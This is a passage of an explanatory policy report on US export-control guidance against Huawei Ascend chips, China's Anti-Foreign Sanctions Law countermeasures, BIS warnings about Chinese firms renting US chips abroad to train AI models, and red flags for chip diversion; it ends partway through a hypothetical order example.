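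The State Department responded by assembling a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft, according to Stan (2026), in *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters*. President Xi Jinping visited Cairo in early September and agreed with President Sissi to expand cooperation on AI, but Lee (2026), in *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington*, thought the Americans had come out ahead. The hurried counteroffer suggests that American diplomats did not believe the guidance would stop the sale.

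Malaysia later considered Huawei's chips again. Bloomberg's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026) reported on September 7 that the government was leaning toward them for a national AI project worth 2 billion ringgit ($494 million). This time the project was a real government program, meant to keep national data under Malaysian control, and the chip under consideration was the 910C, which BIS had named.

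Stan (2026) pointed out in *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* that no foreign government had yet openly chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones or publicly defied the guidance. Malaysia's government had not signed anything, and on September 8 Wang (2026) confirmed in *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* that it had not announced a supplier. But it had disowned a much smaller private project in two days and was now seriously considering a larger one of its own, so any fear the guidance had caused in May 2025 had evidently faded.

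Huawei can also sell Ascend computing without exporting the chips. On November 30, 2026, it opened its Ascend 950 cloud service to customers outside China, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). A customer in Brazil could rent the chips even if they were in a data center in China.

It is uncertain whether that customer would be "using" the chips under General Prohibition 10. In ordinary language, somebody who trains an AI model on a rented chip is using the chip. But the customer never possesses the chip and may not know what kind it is, and BIS did not mention cloud customers in the guidance. Cloud customers would also be much harder to find than a company that imports servers.

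### Whether BIS has punished anyone

As of early December 2026, BIS does not appear to have publicly penalized anyone for buying or using an Ascend chip. By August 2025, BIS was describing its broad reading of the guidance to industry groups, but Lichtenbaum cited no such case that month. BIS may have warned companies privately.

The lack of a known enforcement case does not prove that the guidance failed, since there would also be no cases if companies had heeded the warning. Few companies outside China seem to have had Ascend chips, and BIS had little to gain from taking a doubtful case to a judge who might reject the presumption. The chips had many users inside China, but BIS had no practical way to penalize them.

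A Malaysian purchase would give BIS a harder choice. The state-linked company Telekom Malaysia would manage the project, according to Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project*. BIS could threaten the company's access to American technology, but this would cause a dispute with a government whose help it wants in stopping chip smuggling. If BIS did nothing, other governments would have good reason to doubt that it would act against them.

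## How the Chinese government responded

On May 21, 2025, eight days after the date on the guidance, China's Ministry of Commerce threatened legal consequences for companies that gave up Ascend chips to satisfy BIS. It based the threat on the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, a 2021 statute against helping other countries penalize Chinese companies.

### The statements of May 2025

The guidance came at an awkward time because Commerce's first press release about Ascend chips was dated May 12, the same day the American and Chinese governments announced a truce in their trade war. The truce followed talks between their officials in Geneva on May 10 and 11. The United States cut its tariffs on Chinese goods from 145 percent to 30 percent, and China lowered its own to 10 percent, according to Fortune.

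The Ministry of Commerce first responded publicly at its regular press conference on May 15, 2025. Spokesperson He Yongqian said the United States had "abused its export control measures" and restricted Chinese chips "under baseless pretexts". Earlier in the press conference, the spokesperson had praised the Geneva talks for their "substantial progress", but did not yet connect them to the export controls.

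At the Foreign Ministry's regular press conference on May 16, 2025, a reporter asked about both the Ascend guidance and the companion warning on training Chinese AI models with US chips. Spokesperson Lin Jian answered both questions together. He accused Washington of "long-arm jurisdiction", the usual Chinese term for applying a country's laws abroad, and said China "absolutely does not accept it".

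By May 19, the US Commerce Department had removed the words "anywhere in the world" from its press release. China's Ministry of Commerce acknowledged the change that day but said the "discriminatory nature" of the guidance was the same as before, according to *China urges U.S. to correct discriminatory chip export guidance* (2025), by the state broadcaster CGTN. The ministry also complained that the United States was trying to control how Chinese companies use Chinese chips inside China. It now said the guidance seriously violated the Geneva consensus, and that the ministry had already protested through the two governments' consultation channels.

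The warning to companies followed on May 21. According to *China calls U.S. attempt to ban Chinese chips "unilateral bullying and protectionism"* (2025), an English report by the state news agency Xinhua, anyone who carries out the US measures or helps to do so "could be in violation of China's laws and regulations". Xinhua did not name a law, but in the fuller translation in Geopolitechs' *China Invokes its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Chip War*, the ministry names the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law.

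Like BIS, the ministry hedged its threats to companies. It said the US measures were "suspected" of discriminating against Chinese companies, and that anyone who obeyed them "may" be breaking Chinese law.

BIS did not respond when asked about the threat, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Threatens Legal Action on Firms Complying With US Guidance* (2025), and it kept the guidance in place.

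### The guidance in the trade talks

The text of the Geneva truce gives little support to China's charge that the guidance broke it. In the joint statement of May 12, both countries promised to lower tariffs, and China also promised to suspend or remove the non-tariff countermeasures it had taken since April 2. The United States said nothing about export controls. Beijing could still reasonably complain that Washington had announced a new restriction on China's leading chip company within a day of the truce.

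On June 2 the ministry again objected to the AI chip guidance, putting it first on a list of US measures that it said had undermined the truce, according to Xinhua's *U.S. seriously undermines consensus reached during talks in Geneva* (2025). The other measures were a halt to sales of chip-design software to China and a plan to revoke Chinese students' visas.

In reply, President Trump wrote on May 30 that China had itself "totally violated" the agreement. American officials mainly complained that China was still withholding rare earth minerals and magnets. China had imposed a licensing requirement on several rare earths on April 4, so the officials could at least cite a sentence in the joint statement to support their complaint. Lin denied the accusation in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on June 3, 2025* and again listed "new chip export controls" among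 the American breaches.

The two sides met in London a week later. In early July the United States lifted its restrictions on chip-design software, and later that month it told Nvidia it would approve H20 sales. Neither government announced any concession on the Ascend guidance. China probably cared more about the software than about the guidance. Its chip designers needed the software immediately, while the guidance was a warning to foreign buyers, and Huawei could hardly make enough Ascend chips for customers in China.

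On September 13, a day before another round of talks in Madrid, China opened two trade investigations. One was an anti-dumping case against American analog chips, simple components that handle signals such as sound and voltage. *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on China's Initiation of an Anti-Dumping Investigation* explains the case in almost the same words as Lin's answer of May 16, including the phrase "long-arm jurisdiction". The other concerned American discrimination against Chinese chips in general. *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on China's Initiation of an Anti-Discrimination Investigation* cites "a series" of measures over recent years, so the Ascend guidance was at most one grievance among many.

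After Trump and Xi met in Busan in October 2025, the White House said that China would end its investigations of American chip companies. China had apparently opened the investigations at least partly to have something to trade away.

### How the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law works

China's legislature passed the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law on June 10, 2021, after the United States and the European Union imposed sanctions over Hong Kong and Xinjiang. Huang and Tang (2021), two legal scholars at Wuhan University, go through the law article by article in *China Enacts the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law*.

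Article 12, the central provision for companies, forbids any organization or individual from carrying out, or helping to carry out, a foreign country's "discriminatory restrictive measures" against Chinese citizens or organizations. The ban also covers people outside China. A company that breaks it can face two kinds of consequences.

One is action by the government, which can put people and organizations on a countermeasures list if they took part, directly or indirectly, in drafting, deciding on or implementing the foreign measure. The list can also include their close relatives, senior executives and companies they control. Officials can then refuse visas, deport people, freeze property in China, and forbid anyone in China to do business with those on the list. They can also take "other necessary measures", which new regulations spelled out in March 2025. According to Mondaq's *China Further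 Formalizes Its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Legal Arsenal*, these include fines, limits on trade and investment, and restrictions on sending data. Courts cannot review these decisions, though officials may lift a measure if the circumstances behind it change.

A Chinese company can also sue if it suffers a loss because someone obeyed a foreign measure. It can ask a Chinese court to order that party to stop and to pay compensation.

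It is less clear whether an export control notice counts as a discriminatory restrictive measure. In 2021, Huang and Tang thought the law was aimed mainly at sanctions over China's internal affairs, such as Xinjiang and Taiwan, and might not apply to other disputes. After the regulations of March 2025, Morrison Foerster (2025) concluded that export controls targeting Chinese companies "fall squarely within this definition". Morrison Foerster's view fits the ministry's later conduct better, but neither view settles whether the definition covers the Ascend guidance, which also applies to chips from D:5 countries other than China.

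Under rules from January 2021, usually called the Blocking Rules, China's Ministry of Commerce can issue a prohibition order forbidding anyone in China to obey a particular foreign measure. Mondaq's *China Boosts Enforcement of Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law* points out that Chinese law does not otherwise say which foreign measures are discriminatory. The ministry could have removed the doubt by issuing such an order in May 2025, but it did not, so companies had to guess how seriously to take a spokesperson's statement.

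### A company caught between the two laws

Suppose a Singaporean cloud company rents out Nvidia chips in Singapore and also runs a data center in Shanghai. In April 2025, its Shanghai subsidiary signs a contract to buy $10 million worth of Ascend 910B servers from a Chinese reseller, for delivery in June. BIS publishes the guidance after the contract is signed but before the servers are due.

If the subsidiary takes the servers, BIS could seek a penalty of up to $20 million. It could also cut off the parent company's supply of Nvidia chips, which would hurt far more.

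If the subsidiary cancels and gives the guidance as its reason, the reseller can sue it in Shanghai under Article 12. Two cases suggest the reseller would have a good chance of winning.

In the first, a foreign customer owed a Chinese marine engineering company about 84 million yuan ($12 million) for work on a ship. The customer stopped paying in June 2024, when the US Treasury put the Chinese company on its sanctions list. According to Morrison Foerster, a court in Nanjing seized the customer's ship in China and accepted a lawsuit under Article 12, although the contract called for arbitration. The parties settled that November without a ruling on the merits, and the Chinese company got its money.

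In a later case, a Singaporean shipping company loaded electronic goods worth 4.99 million yuan, bound for Panama, and then refused to deliver them because their Hong Kong owner was under US restrictions. A Shanghai court ordered the company to pay their full value plus interest. China's Supreme People's Court published the judgment as a model case on June 24, 2026, and Squire Patton Boggs' *China's first court decision rejecting compliance with foreign sanctions* calls it the first to apply the law. The judgment does not bind other Chinese courts as a precedent would in the United States, but they are likely to follow it.

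The shipping company was in a similar position to the cloud company. HSF Kramer, another law firm, notes that the carrier was not obeying an American order and had acted out of fear of American penalties. The court held that this still amounted to helping carry out the foreign measure. It also held that Article 12 applies whatever law the parties chose for their contract. Squire Patton Boggs concludes that a clause allowing a company to withdraw because of foreign sanctions may no longer protect it in China. The firm thinks the Hong Kong company may have been on the Entity List, in which case US law did not necessarily stop a Singaporean carrier from serving it. The cloud company would have a better excuse, since General Prohibition 10 does cover buying the chips, but nothing in the court's reasoning suggests that this would help.

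The cloud company could ask BIS for a waiver, much as the customer in Nanjing got a US Treasury license to pay into court, or it could look for a genuine commercial reason to cancel, such as late delivery. A company that has not yet ordered anything is much safer, because it can buy Nvidia servers for its next data center without breaking a contract or explaining its choice. A reseller that had only hoped for the order would find it hard to prove a loss.

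The strength of the Chinese threat also depends on a company's ties to China. Huang and Tang doubt that a Chinese court could do much to a foreign company without assets there. A Malaysian data center operator with no Chinese business would therefore have more to fear from BIS than from a Chinese court, while a bank with branches in Shanghai and New York would have to worry about both.

### Whether Beijing carried out the threat

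As of early December 2026, China does not appear to have publicly punished anyone for following the Ascend guidance. Neither of the two court cases was about AI chips.

The closest thing to an exception is TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to see who made them. In early October 2025 it reported that samples of the Ascend 910C contained parts from TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix. Within a week China had put TechInsights on its Unreliable Entity List, which restricts foreign companies' dealings with China. According to *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on Measures Concerning the Unreliable Entity List*, the companies listed that day had, among other things, "assisted foreign governments in suppressing Chinese enterprises". But the commerce ministry gave one set of reasons for the whole group and did not mention the guidance. TechInsights had also angered Beijing by analyzing Huawei's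 chips for years.

China gained stronger legal tools in April 2026, when its cabinet, the State Council, issued Decree 834 on supply chains and Decree 835 on what it calls improper extraterritorial jurisdiction. Under Decree 834, foreign companies that disrupt supplies to Chinese ones can face investigations, trade restrictions and investment bans, according to Jones Day's *Caught in the Crossfire* (2026).

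Decree 835 is unusually well suited to countering the Ascend guidance. Article 6 has officials consider whether the conduct a foreign country regulates has an "appropriate" connection to that country (reproduced in Xinhua's *Regulations on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial Jurisdiction*, 2026). Chinese officials could easily call the American link to a foreign purchase of Ascend chips inappropriate. If they announce such a finding, nobody may carry out the foreign measure. A Chinese citizen or organization with a special need to comply can apply for permission, and the cloud company's Shanghai subsidiary might qualify.

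But Beijing first used these powers in other disputes. On May 2, 2026, the Ministry of Commerce issued its first prohibition order under the older Blocking Rules, against US sanctions on five Chinese refineries linked to trade with Iran. On May 15, the Ministry of Justice applied Decree 835 to an EU subsidy investigation of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security equipment. Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026) notes that such measures "have thus far been used sparingly". The second use of Decree 835 was also against an EU investigation, according to CMS's *State Council Decree 835 countering unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction measures in practice*.

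The Ministry of Commerce again responded with a statement after BIS issued its May 31, 2026 guidance on chip sales to Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries. On June 4, He Yongqian said that the United States had "repeatedly used national security as a pretext" (CGTN, 2026).

Beijing had reasons not to issue a formal order over Ascend. Such an order would have forced every multinational in China to choose a side openly while the government was trying to attract foreign investors. There may also have been few targets, since hardly any foreign company seems to have publicly canceled an Ascend purchase because of the guidance. Even without a test case, the threat could make companies reluctant to cite the guidance in writing as their reason for avoiding Huawei.

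### Beijing's campaign against Nvidia chips

The Chinese government had also been steering its own companies away from American chips since before the guidance. Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that regulators were discouraging purchases of Nvidia's H20. They did so informally because they did not want to handicap China's AI developers.

The pressure grew after Washington let H20 sales resume in the summer of 2025:

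- **July 31:** The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" security risks in the H20. Nvidia denied that its chips had any.
- **August:** Officials urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work, according to Bloomberg.
- **September:** The regulator told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a newer Nvidia chip made for China, the Financial Times reported.
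- **November:** Reuters reported that new data centers with state funding had to use Chinese AI chips, and that projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove foreign ones.

Chinese authorities also resisted the H200. In January 2026, the month BIS opened the way for sales, Chinese customs officials told agents that the chip was not permitted, according to Reuters. By the end of the month, Beijing had reportedly cleared some purchases, but few of the chips had arrived by July.

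The Ascend guidance probably had little to do with China's actions against Nvidia. When the Chinese internet regulator summoned the company, it cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. The Financial Times reported that Chinese officials were also offended by a July remark from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, that the United States wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology. Both grievances were newer than the guidance and concerned Nvidia's chips directly.

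Financial support for Chinese chips began even earlier. In May 2024 the government set up the third round of its national chip fund, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). Local governments later cut electricity bills by up to half for data centers that used Chinese chips, which consume more power than Nvidia's for the same work. Beijing would very likely have provided this support without the guidance, because the chip controls since 2022 had already shown that Washington could cut off China's supply of chips. Similarly, Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) traces the decrees of April 2026 to a series of Chinese rules that began in 2020.

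The guidance more plausibly caused the protests of May and June 2025 and the threat to use the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law against companies that avoided Ascend chips. It may also have slightly strengthened the case for self-sufficiency, because BIS had claimed authority over Chinese chips in Chinese data centers. But no Chinese official seems to have cited the guidance as the reason for a particular subsidy or purchasing rule.

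The Ministry of Commerce argued on May 19 that the American restrictions would weaken the US technology industry. Two days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, similarly called the export controls a failure, according to DW (2025). He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from almost 95 percent to 50 percent since the start of the Biden administration. Nvidia had an interest in looser controls, and nearly all of that decline came before BIS mentioned Ascend.

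## The warning about training Chinese AI models on US chips

A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could still rent them in another country. BIS addressed this practice in another of the documents it issued on May 13, 2025, the two-page *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. It listed situations in which existing license requirements could apply when somebody uses American chips to train an AI model for a company headquartered in China, Macau or another D:5 country. The statement did not create a new license requirement.

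### Why renting a chip was not an export

The EAR regulate the movement of goods, software and technology. In a January 2009 advisory opinion, BIS concluded that providing computing power over a network is a service outside the EAR, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology" to the user. The provider therefore did not have to ask about a customer's nationality, and it was not the exporter when a customer abroad downloaded the results. It would still be exporting if it sent the customer controlled software or unpublished technical manuals.

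BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same reasoning to software that people use online without downloading it.

The 2009 inquiry concerned a provider that ran customers' jobs on whichever machines in a large network were free and could not see what they were running. An AI developer today may instead lease thousands of chips in one building for a year. BIS's reasoning covered such leases too, because it did not depend on whether the provider could see what its customers were running.

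BIS left these opinions in place when it began restricting AI chips in 2022. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), companies in countries such as China could generally still use chips remotely if the chips were in the United States or in a country to which they could be exported without a license. Sending an H100 from Malaysia to Hangzhou required a license that BIS would almost certainly refuse, but an engineer in Hangzhou could normally log in to the same chip in Malaysia without one.

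In its 2009 opinion, BIS did warn that Americans could need a license even for a service outside the EAR if they knew the service would directly assist certain work on missiles or on chemical or biological weapons. The 2025 policy statement builds on this warning.

### The catch-all controls

Most license requirements for AI chips depend on what the chip can do and where it is going. Part 744 of the EAR also contains "catch-all" controls, which depend on what the buyer will do with an item and can cover goods that otherwise need no license. The policy statement relies on two kinds of catch-all controls.

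One of the two controls covers weapons of mass destruction (nuclear, chemical and biological weapons) and the missiles that could carry them. The other covers military intelligence. Under BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, a seller needs a license for any item subject to the EAR if it knows, when it ships the item, that the item is "entirely or in part" for a military-intelligence use in China, Russia or certain other countries. BIS also restricts sales to military-intelligence organizations themselves. These are the intelligence and reconnaissance branches of a country's armed forces or national guard, so the term does not cover every company that sells to the Chinese military.

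In the policy statement, BIS linked these controls to AI by determining that access to advanced chips for training models "has the potential to enable" military-intelligence and weapons uses in D:5 countries and Macau. However, the military-intelligence control does not name Macau or some D:5 countries, such as Libya, so the weapons controls would matter more for training done on behalf of a Libyan company.

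### What a party has to know

BIS described three situations in which a license requirement might apply:

| Situation | Who might need a license | What that party must know about the training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone ships chips to a foreign cloud provider or another party | The shipper | The provider will use them to train a model for a company based in a D:5 country or Macau |
| Chips already abroad get a new user or a new use within the same country | The party making the change | The recipient will use them for such training |
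| An American does work or provides other support | The American | The work will be used for such training or may assist it |

None of this requires a license unless the party also knows that somebody will use the finished model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. BIS stated this condition only in the sentence introducing the three items. A reader who went straight to the items could easily conclude that training any model for a Chinese company required a license.

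The first situation is the simplest, because a shipment of chips is plainly an export or reexport. The second fits cloud rental less well, because BIS refers to a "transferee" who will use the chips, and a cloud provider normally keeps the chips it rents out. However, a change of end use also counts as a transfer, so a provider could make a transfer while keeping the chips, for example by switching them from a bank's work to a Chinese military project. BIS called the statement an "update" to its earlier advisory opinions, which suggests that it no longer wanted cloud providers to rely on those opinions in such cases.

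The third situation covers the most kinds of activity because BIS included any "contract, service, or employment". It applies only to "U.S. persons", which include American citizens and permanent residents wherever they work, and companies organized under US law. It therefore covers an American technician at a Malaysian data center but not a Malaysian colleague doing the same job.

BIS defined training as feeding large quantities of data into a model while using optimization algorithms to improve its performance. It set no minimum model size or amount of computing power. It referred only to parties "headquartered" in the listed countries, whereas its rules on chip sales also mention subsidiaries with a parent company there. If Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary trained a model, BIS would probably say that it did so on Alibaba's behalf, but the subsidiary could argue that it was training the model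 for itself.

### The broader warning in the press release

Commerce described the policy statement much more broadly in its press release. The release's original text, quoted in Engadget's *President Biden's rule restricting US AI chip exports has been rescinded*, warned of the consequences of allowing American chips to be used for "training and inference of Chinese AI models". Inference means running a finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question. The policy statement does not mention inference, and its warning about license requirements covers only models for weapons or military intelligence.

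The phrase "Chinese AI models" can also mean either models that originated in China or models trained by or for Chinese companies. An American company that adapts a free Alibaba model for its own customers is training a Chinese model, but the policy statement does not cover it because the training is not for a Chinese company. A Chinese company that trains its own version of an American model on rented chips could fall under the statement.

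A data center that ran finished models for Chinese military intelligence would still be at legal risk, because the military-intelligence control covers any such use, not just training. But a company that read only the press release could have thought hosting a Chinese shopping chatbot was now illegal. In the release's title, the Bureau of Industry and Security also said Commerce was strengthening its chip controls, although the policy statement only interpreted existing ones.

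### A data center in Johor

Suppose a Malaysian-owned company in Johor orders 125 servers from a dealer in Singapore in July 2025. Each server holds eight H100s, and the company plans to rent all 1,000 chips to an AI developer in Hangzhou for a year. The order totals about 15.8 million TPP, which is small enough for the AI Diffusion Rule's exception for modest purchases, so shipping the chips to Malaysia does not by itself require the dealer to get a license.

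If the developer makes a shopping assistant and nothing suggests military work, nobody needs a license. The dealer and the data center may know that they are helping to train a Chinese model, but they have no knowledge of a prohibited use.

The dealer needs a license if it learns before shipping that the developer will spend a tenth of the computing time on a model that analyzes satellite images for a Chinese military-intelligence agency. The control applies even to items that are only partly for such a use. If the dealer ships the servers without a license and the data center knows this when it accepts them, the data center violates General Prohibition 10.

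If the dealer instead ships the servers in good faith and the developer takes on the intelligence project six months later, the dealer is safe, because its liability depends on what it knew when it shipped them. If the data center learns of the project and lets it go ahead, BIS could treat the change of end use as an unlicensed transfer. The data center could reply that it only provided a service, which BIS said in a 2009 opinion was outside the EAR. An American engineer who knowingly kept the servers running for the project could not use that defense, because the same opinion says that restrictions on Americans can cover such services.

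Most real customers would be harder to judge. The Pentagon put Tencent on its list of Chinese military companies in January 2025, and in June 2025 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had supported China's military and intelligence operations. A data center operator that rented chips to DeepSeek after that report would have more trouble denying knowledge than one that rented them to a video game studio. But neither the report nor the Pentagon's list showed what a particular cluster would be used for.

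In the policy statement, BIS also warned companies not to "self-blind" to avoid license requirements. If the Hangzhou developer refuses to say what its model is for, the data center's operator has good reason to keep asking. In 2009, by contrast, BIS told providers that they did not have to ask where their customers came from.

Lawyers disagreed somewhat about how much the statement itself changed exporters' obligations. Mondaq's *US Export Controls on AI Diffusion Officially Paused* argues that the May 2025 documents "confer" knowledge on exporters, which can trigger license requirements for items that would not otherwise need one. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* focuses more on companies' duty to investigate their customers.

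Morrison Foerster's emphasis fits this document better. BIS wrote here only that training has the "potential" to enable dangerous uses, whereas its Ascend guidance used the phrase "high probability", which echoes the legal definition of knowledge. A company that reads this warning has reason to ask questions, but it has not learned that its own customer is probably working for military intelligence.

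The Johor company could be put on the Entity List even if it broke no rule. BIS threatened to list foreign companies that train models on behalf of Chinese companies if those models "could support" weapons or military-intelligence uses, "even where no violation of the EAR occurs". BIS does not have to prove knowledge to list a company.

If the Hangzhou developer owned the data center, the dealer would need a license whatever the model was for. Under BIS's May 2026 interpretation, the dealer could be liable even if it honestly believed the owner was a Malaysian company, because this requirement does not depend on what the dealer knew, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026). Chinese companies therefore had a reason to let someone else own the data center.

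### How much Chinese companies rented

Press reports suggest that Chinese companies rented American chips abroad on a large scale in 2025, both before and after the policy statement. The Wall Street Journal reported in June that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented servers with Nvidia chips. In November, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were among the companies training their newest models in Southeast Asian data centers, and that this training had increased after Washington restricted the H20 in April.

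*Remote Access Security Act*, an article by the data center services company Introl, reports that the Chinese company INF Tech rented 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through a data center in Indonesia. It also reports that Tencent got access to 15,000 through the Japanese provider Datasection, under contracts worth $1.2 billion. That is $80,000 per chip, which suggests long leases rather than occasional use.

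A Blackwell data center chip has a TPP of roughly 36,000. Tencent's share would therefore come to about

15,000 × 36,000 = 540 million TPP

which equals roughly 34,000 H100s. Meta trained the largest of its Llama 3.1 models on about 16,000 H100s in 2024, so Tencent had rented enough computing power for a very large training run. It was also about two-thirds of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let an ordinary middle-tier country receive through 2027.

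These figures show how many chips the companies could use, but not what they used them for. Tencent, for example, may have used some of its share to run finished models. The reports on training are clearer about purpose but give no total. Nobody seems to have published a reliable estimate of how much of China's AI training took place on rented American chips.

A company can also use a rental deal to hide a sale of chips. US officials suspect the Singapore company Megaspeed of passing Nvidia chips to China. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that Megaspeed is also suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access. Passing on chips and selling remote access would have very different legal consequences, although the customer might train the same model either way.

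The policy statement evidently did not stop ordinary commercial rentals, and BIS had not written it in a way that would. It may have discouraged a few data centers from taking customers with known military ties, but outsiders could not easily tell.

### Whether to allow it

Members of Congress from both parties wanted to restrict the practice. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit power to require licenses for remote access to items under US jurisdiction. John Moolenaar argued that chips in foreign data centers were fueling the Chinese Communist Party's AI ambitions. Republican senator Dave McCormick, who introduced a companion bill, said BIS had "no authority to require a license" for such access. By late March the House bill was in a Senate committee, according to Latham & Watkins.

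The case for a restriction is that a chip is about as useful to a developer whether it is in Hangzhou or Johor. If the chip controls are meant to limit what Chinese companies can train, they achieve little against a company that can rent as many chips as it needs. The catch-all controls do not solve this, because a data center operator may not know what a model is for, and an intelligence agency can later use a general-purpose model that was trained for commercial use. BIS cited this kind of risk, including cyber-espionage and weapons development, when it restricted large-scale remote access in November 2026. The restriction covered both training and running models.

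The first objection is about enforcement. Export Law Blog's *BIS Considers Imposing Export Controls on Remote Access* argues that powerful computers are already all over the world and asks how BIS would find out that a Chinese customer was using one. This objection is stronger for small rentals than for large ones. A customer can hide an hour's use of eight chips by giving a false name, but 15,000 Blackwell chips require a building, a large power supply and a very expensive contract.

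Renting also has some advantages for the United States. The chips stay outside China, the Chinese military cannot take possession of them, and the provider can cut off access if relations worsen. Chinese developers also keep using Nvidia's software and have less reason to buy from Huawei. Large Chinese companies moved toward domestic chips after the new limits on remote access, which gives this argument some support but does not show that those chips will let them train equally good models.

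However, cutting off access to the chips is less effective than it seems. Once training is finished, the developer can download the model's weights and run the model in China, even if the provider then turns off the chips.

The administration's position was also hard to defend as a whole. From January 2026 BIS was willing to consider licenses to sell H200s to companies in China, while American officials treated the rental of chips in Malaysia as a serious loophole. Two differences partly reconcile these positions: H200 buyers had to accept checks on their remote users, which most rental customers did not, and Blackwell chips are considerably more powerful than the H200. But someone who thinks it safe to ship H200s to a company in Hangzhou has little reason to object if that company rents the same chips abroad under similar checks.

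Whether the earlier rentals were all legal remains unsettled. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes from the 2009 and 2014 opinions that US export controls did not bar data centers from offering remote access before November 2026. In its rule that month, BIS commented on the legal status of earlier deployments for Chinese customers, and Morrison Foerster calls those statements "contestable". Wiley's reading is more natural for an ordinary commercial customer, because BIS had told providers that the service was outside the EAR. But a data center that knew it was working for Chinese military intelligence could not safely rely on the 2009 and 2014 opinions.

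## The red flags for chip diversion

Some buyers ship advanced chips on to China, unlike cloud companies that keep the chips on their own premises and rent them to Chinese customers. On May 13, 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* to help sellers recognize buyers who might divert chips. It lists eleven red flags, seven checks, and information that a seller might ask a customer to certify.

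The guidance created no new license requirement. Arnold & Porter's *Rescind and Replace* (2025) describes it as a complement to the general "Know Your Customer" guidance already in the EAR.

### What BIS told sellers to look for

| What the seller looks at | Warning signs |
| --- | --- |
| The customer's history | It received no advanced AI chips before October 2022, or it received some and then bought far more |
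| Ownership and identity | The seller cannot find out whether the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau; the company has almost no presence online, or its English website differs suspiciously from the one in another language; its address is close to that of a party on a US restricted list |
| The address | Nobody will say where the chips will run; the order goes to a freight forwarder, a virtual office or, for more chips than one person could use, a home; the purchaser is in a country for which the chips need a license |
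| The data center | It does not or cannot confirm that it has enough power, cooling and space |
| Evasive answers | The customer won't say where its parent company is; a cloud provider won't confirm that none of its users have their headquarters in China |

The red flags about a buyer's history are too broad to be much use alone. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, a month after the first chip controls, and demand for AI chips then took off almost everywhere. Most large buyers in 2025 had either started buying since then or greatly increased their orders. The red flags about power and delivery are more useful for telling a smuggler from an honest start-up, because an honest buyer needs a site with enough power to run the servers.

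A truthful answer to the question about Chinese users would have raised a red flag even when the business was generally lawful at the time, such as when a cloud provider rented chips to a Chinese game studio.

BIS recommended that sellers check new customers and cloud providers, especially those outside Country Group A:1, which consists mostly of US allies. Sellers should look up when the customer was founded, who owns it, and whether its line of business fits the order. They should also tell the customer that sending the chips on to China or certain other countries requires a license, and get a signed certificate naming the end user and the intended use.

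The data center should confirm in writing that the end user may operate there and that the building can run the servers. BIS called visiting the site or sending an independent auditor best practice. It wanted extra scrutiny for data centers that can supply 10 megawatts or more to such servers. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 10 megawatts could run about 1,000 servers, or 8,000 chips, excluding power for cooling.

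### What a red flag does in law

Under the "Know Your Customer" guidance, a seller who sees nothing suspicious may generally accept a customer's account of who will use the goods. The main legal effect of a red flag is that the seller can no longer simply rely on that account and has to inquire. A red flag is not itself a violation, and the sale can go ahead if the answers explain it. If they don't, BIS advises the seller to refuse the order or submit the facts to BIS and wait.

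This duty matters because the EAR defines knowledge broadly. An unanswered red flag in a dealer's files is evidence that the dealer was aware of a high probability of diversion. Deleting the file or never asking doesn't protect the dealer, because willful avoidance also counts as knowledge. Under the older guidance, a policy of avoiding bad information will usually be an aggravating factor, which can raise the penalty.

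The law firm Hughes Hubbard saw the May 2025 documents as groundwork for more enforcement based on "high probability". That is plausible here, since a server maker could hardly claim that a data center without electricity raised no suspicion. But BIS did not make the seven checks compulsory, so a seller who skips one does not break the law by that omission alone.

### An order for 400 servers

In a hypothetical example, a cloud company in Singapore asks an American server maker in June 2025 for 400 servers with eight H100s each, at a total price of $100 million. The servers are for a data center in Indonesia. BIS is not enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule's license requirement for Indonesia, so the server maker mainly has to establish who the buyer is and whether the chips will stay in Indonesia.

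1. The buyer opened in March 2023 and has never bought advanced chips. The server maker has to ask what a new company will do with 3,200 of them. The buyer sends its business license and signed contracts with its own customers, which is a reasonable answer.
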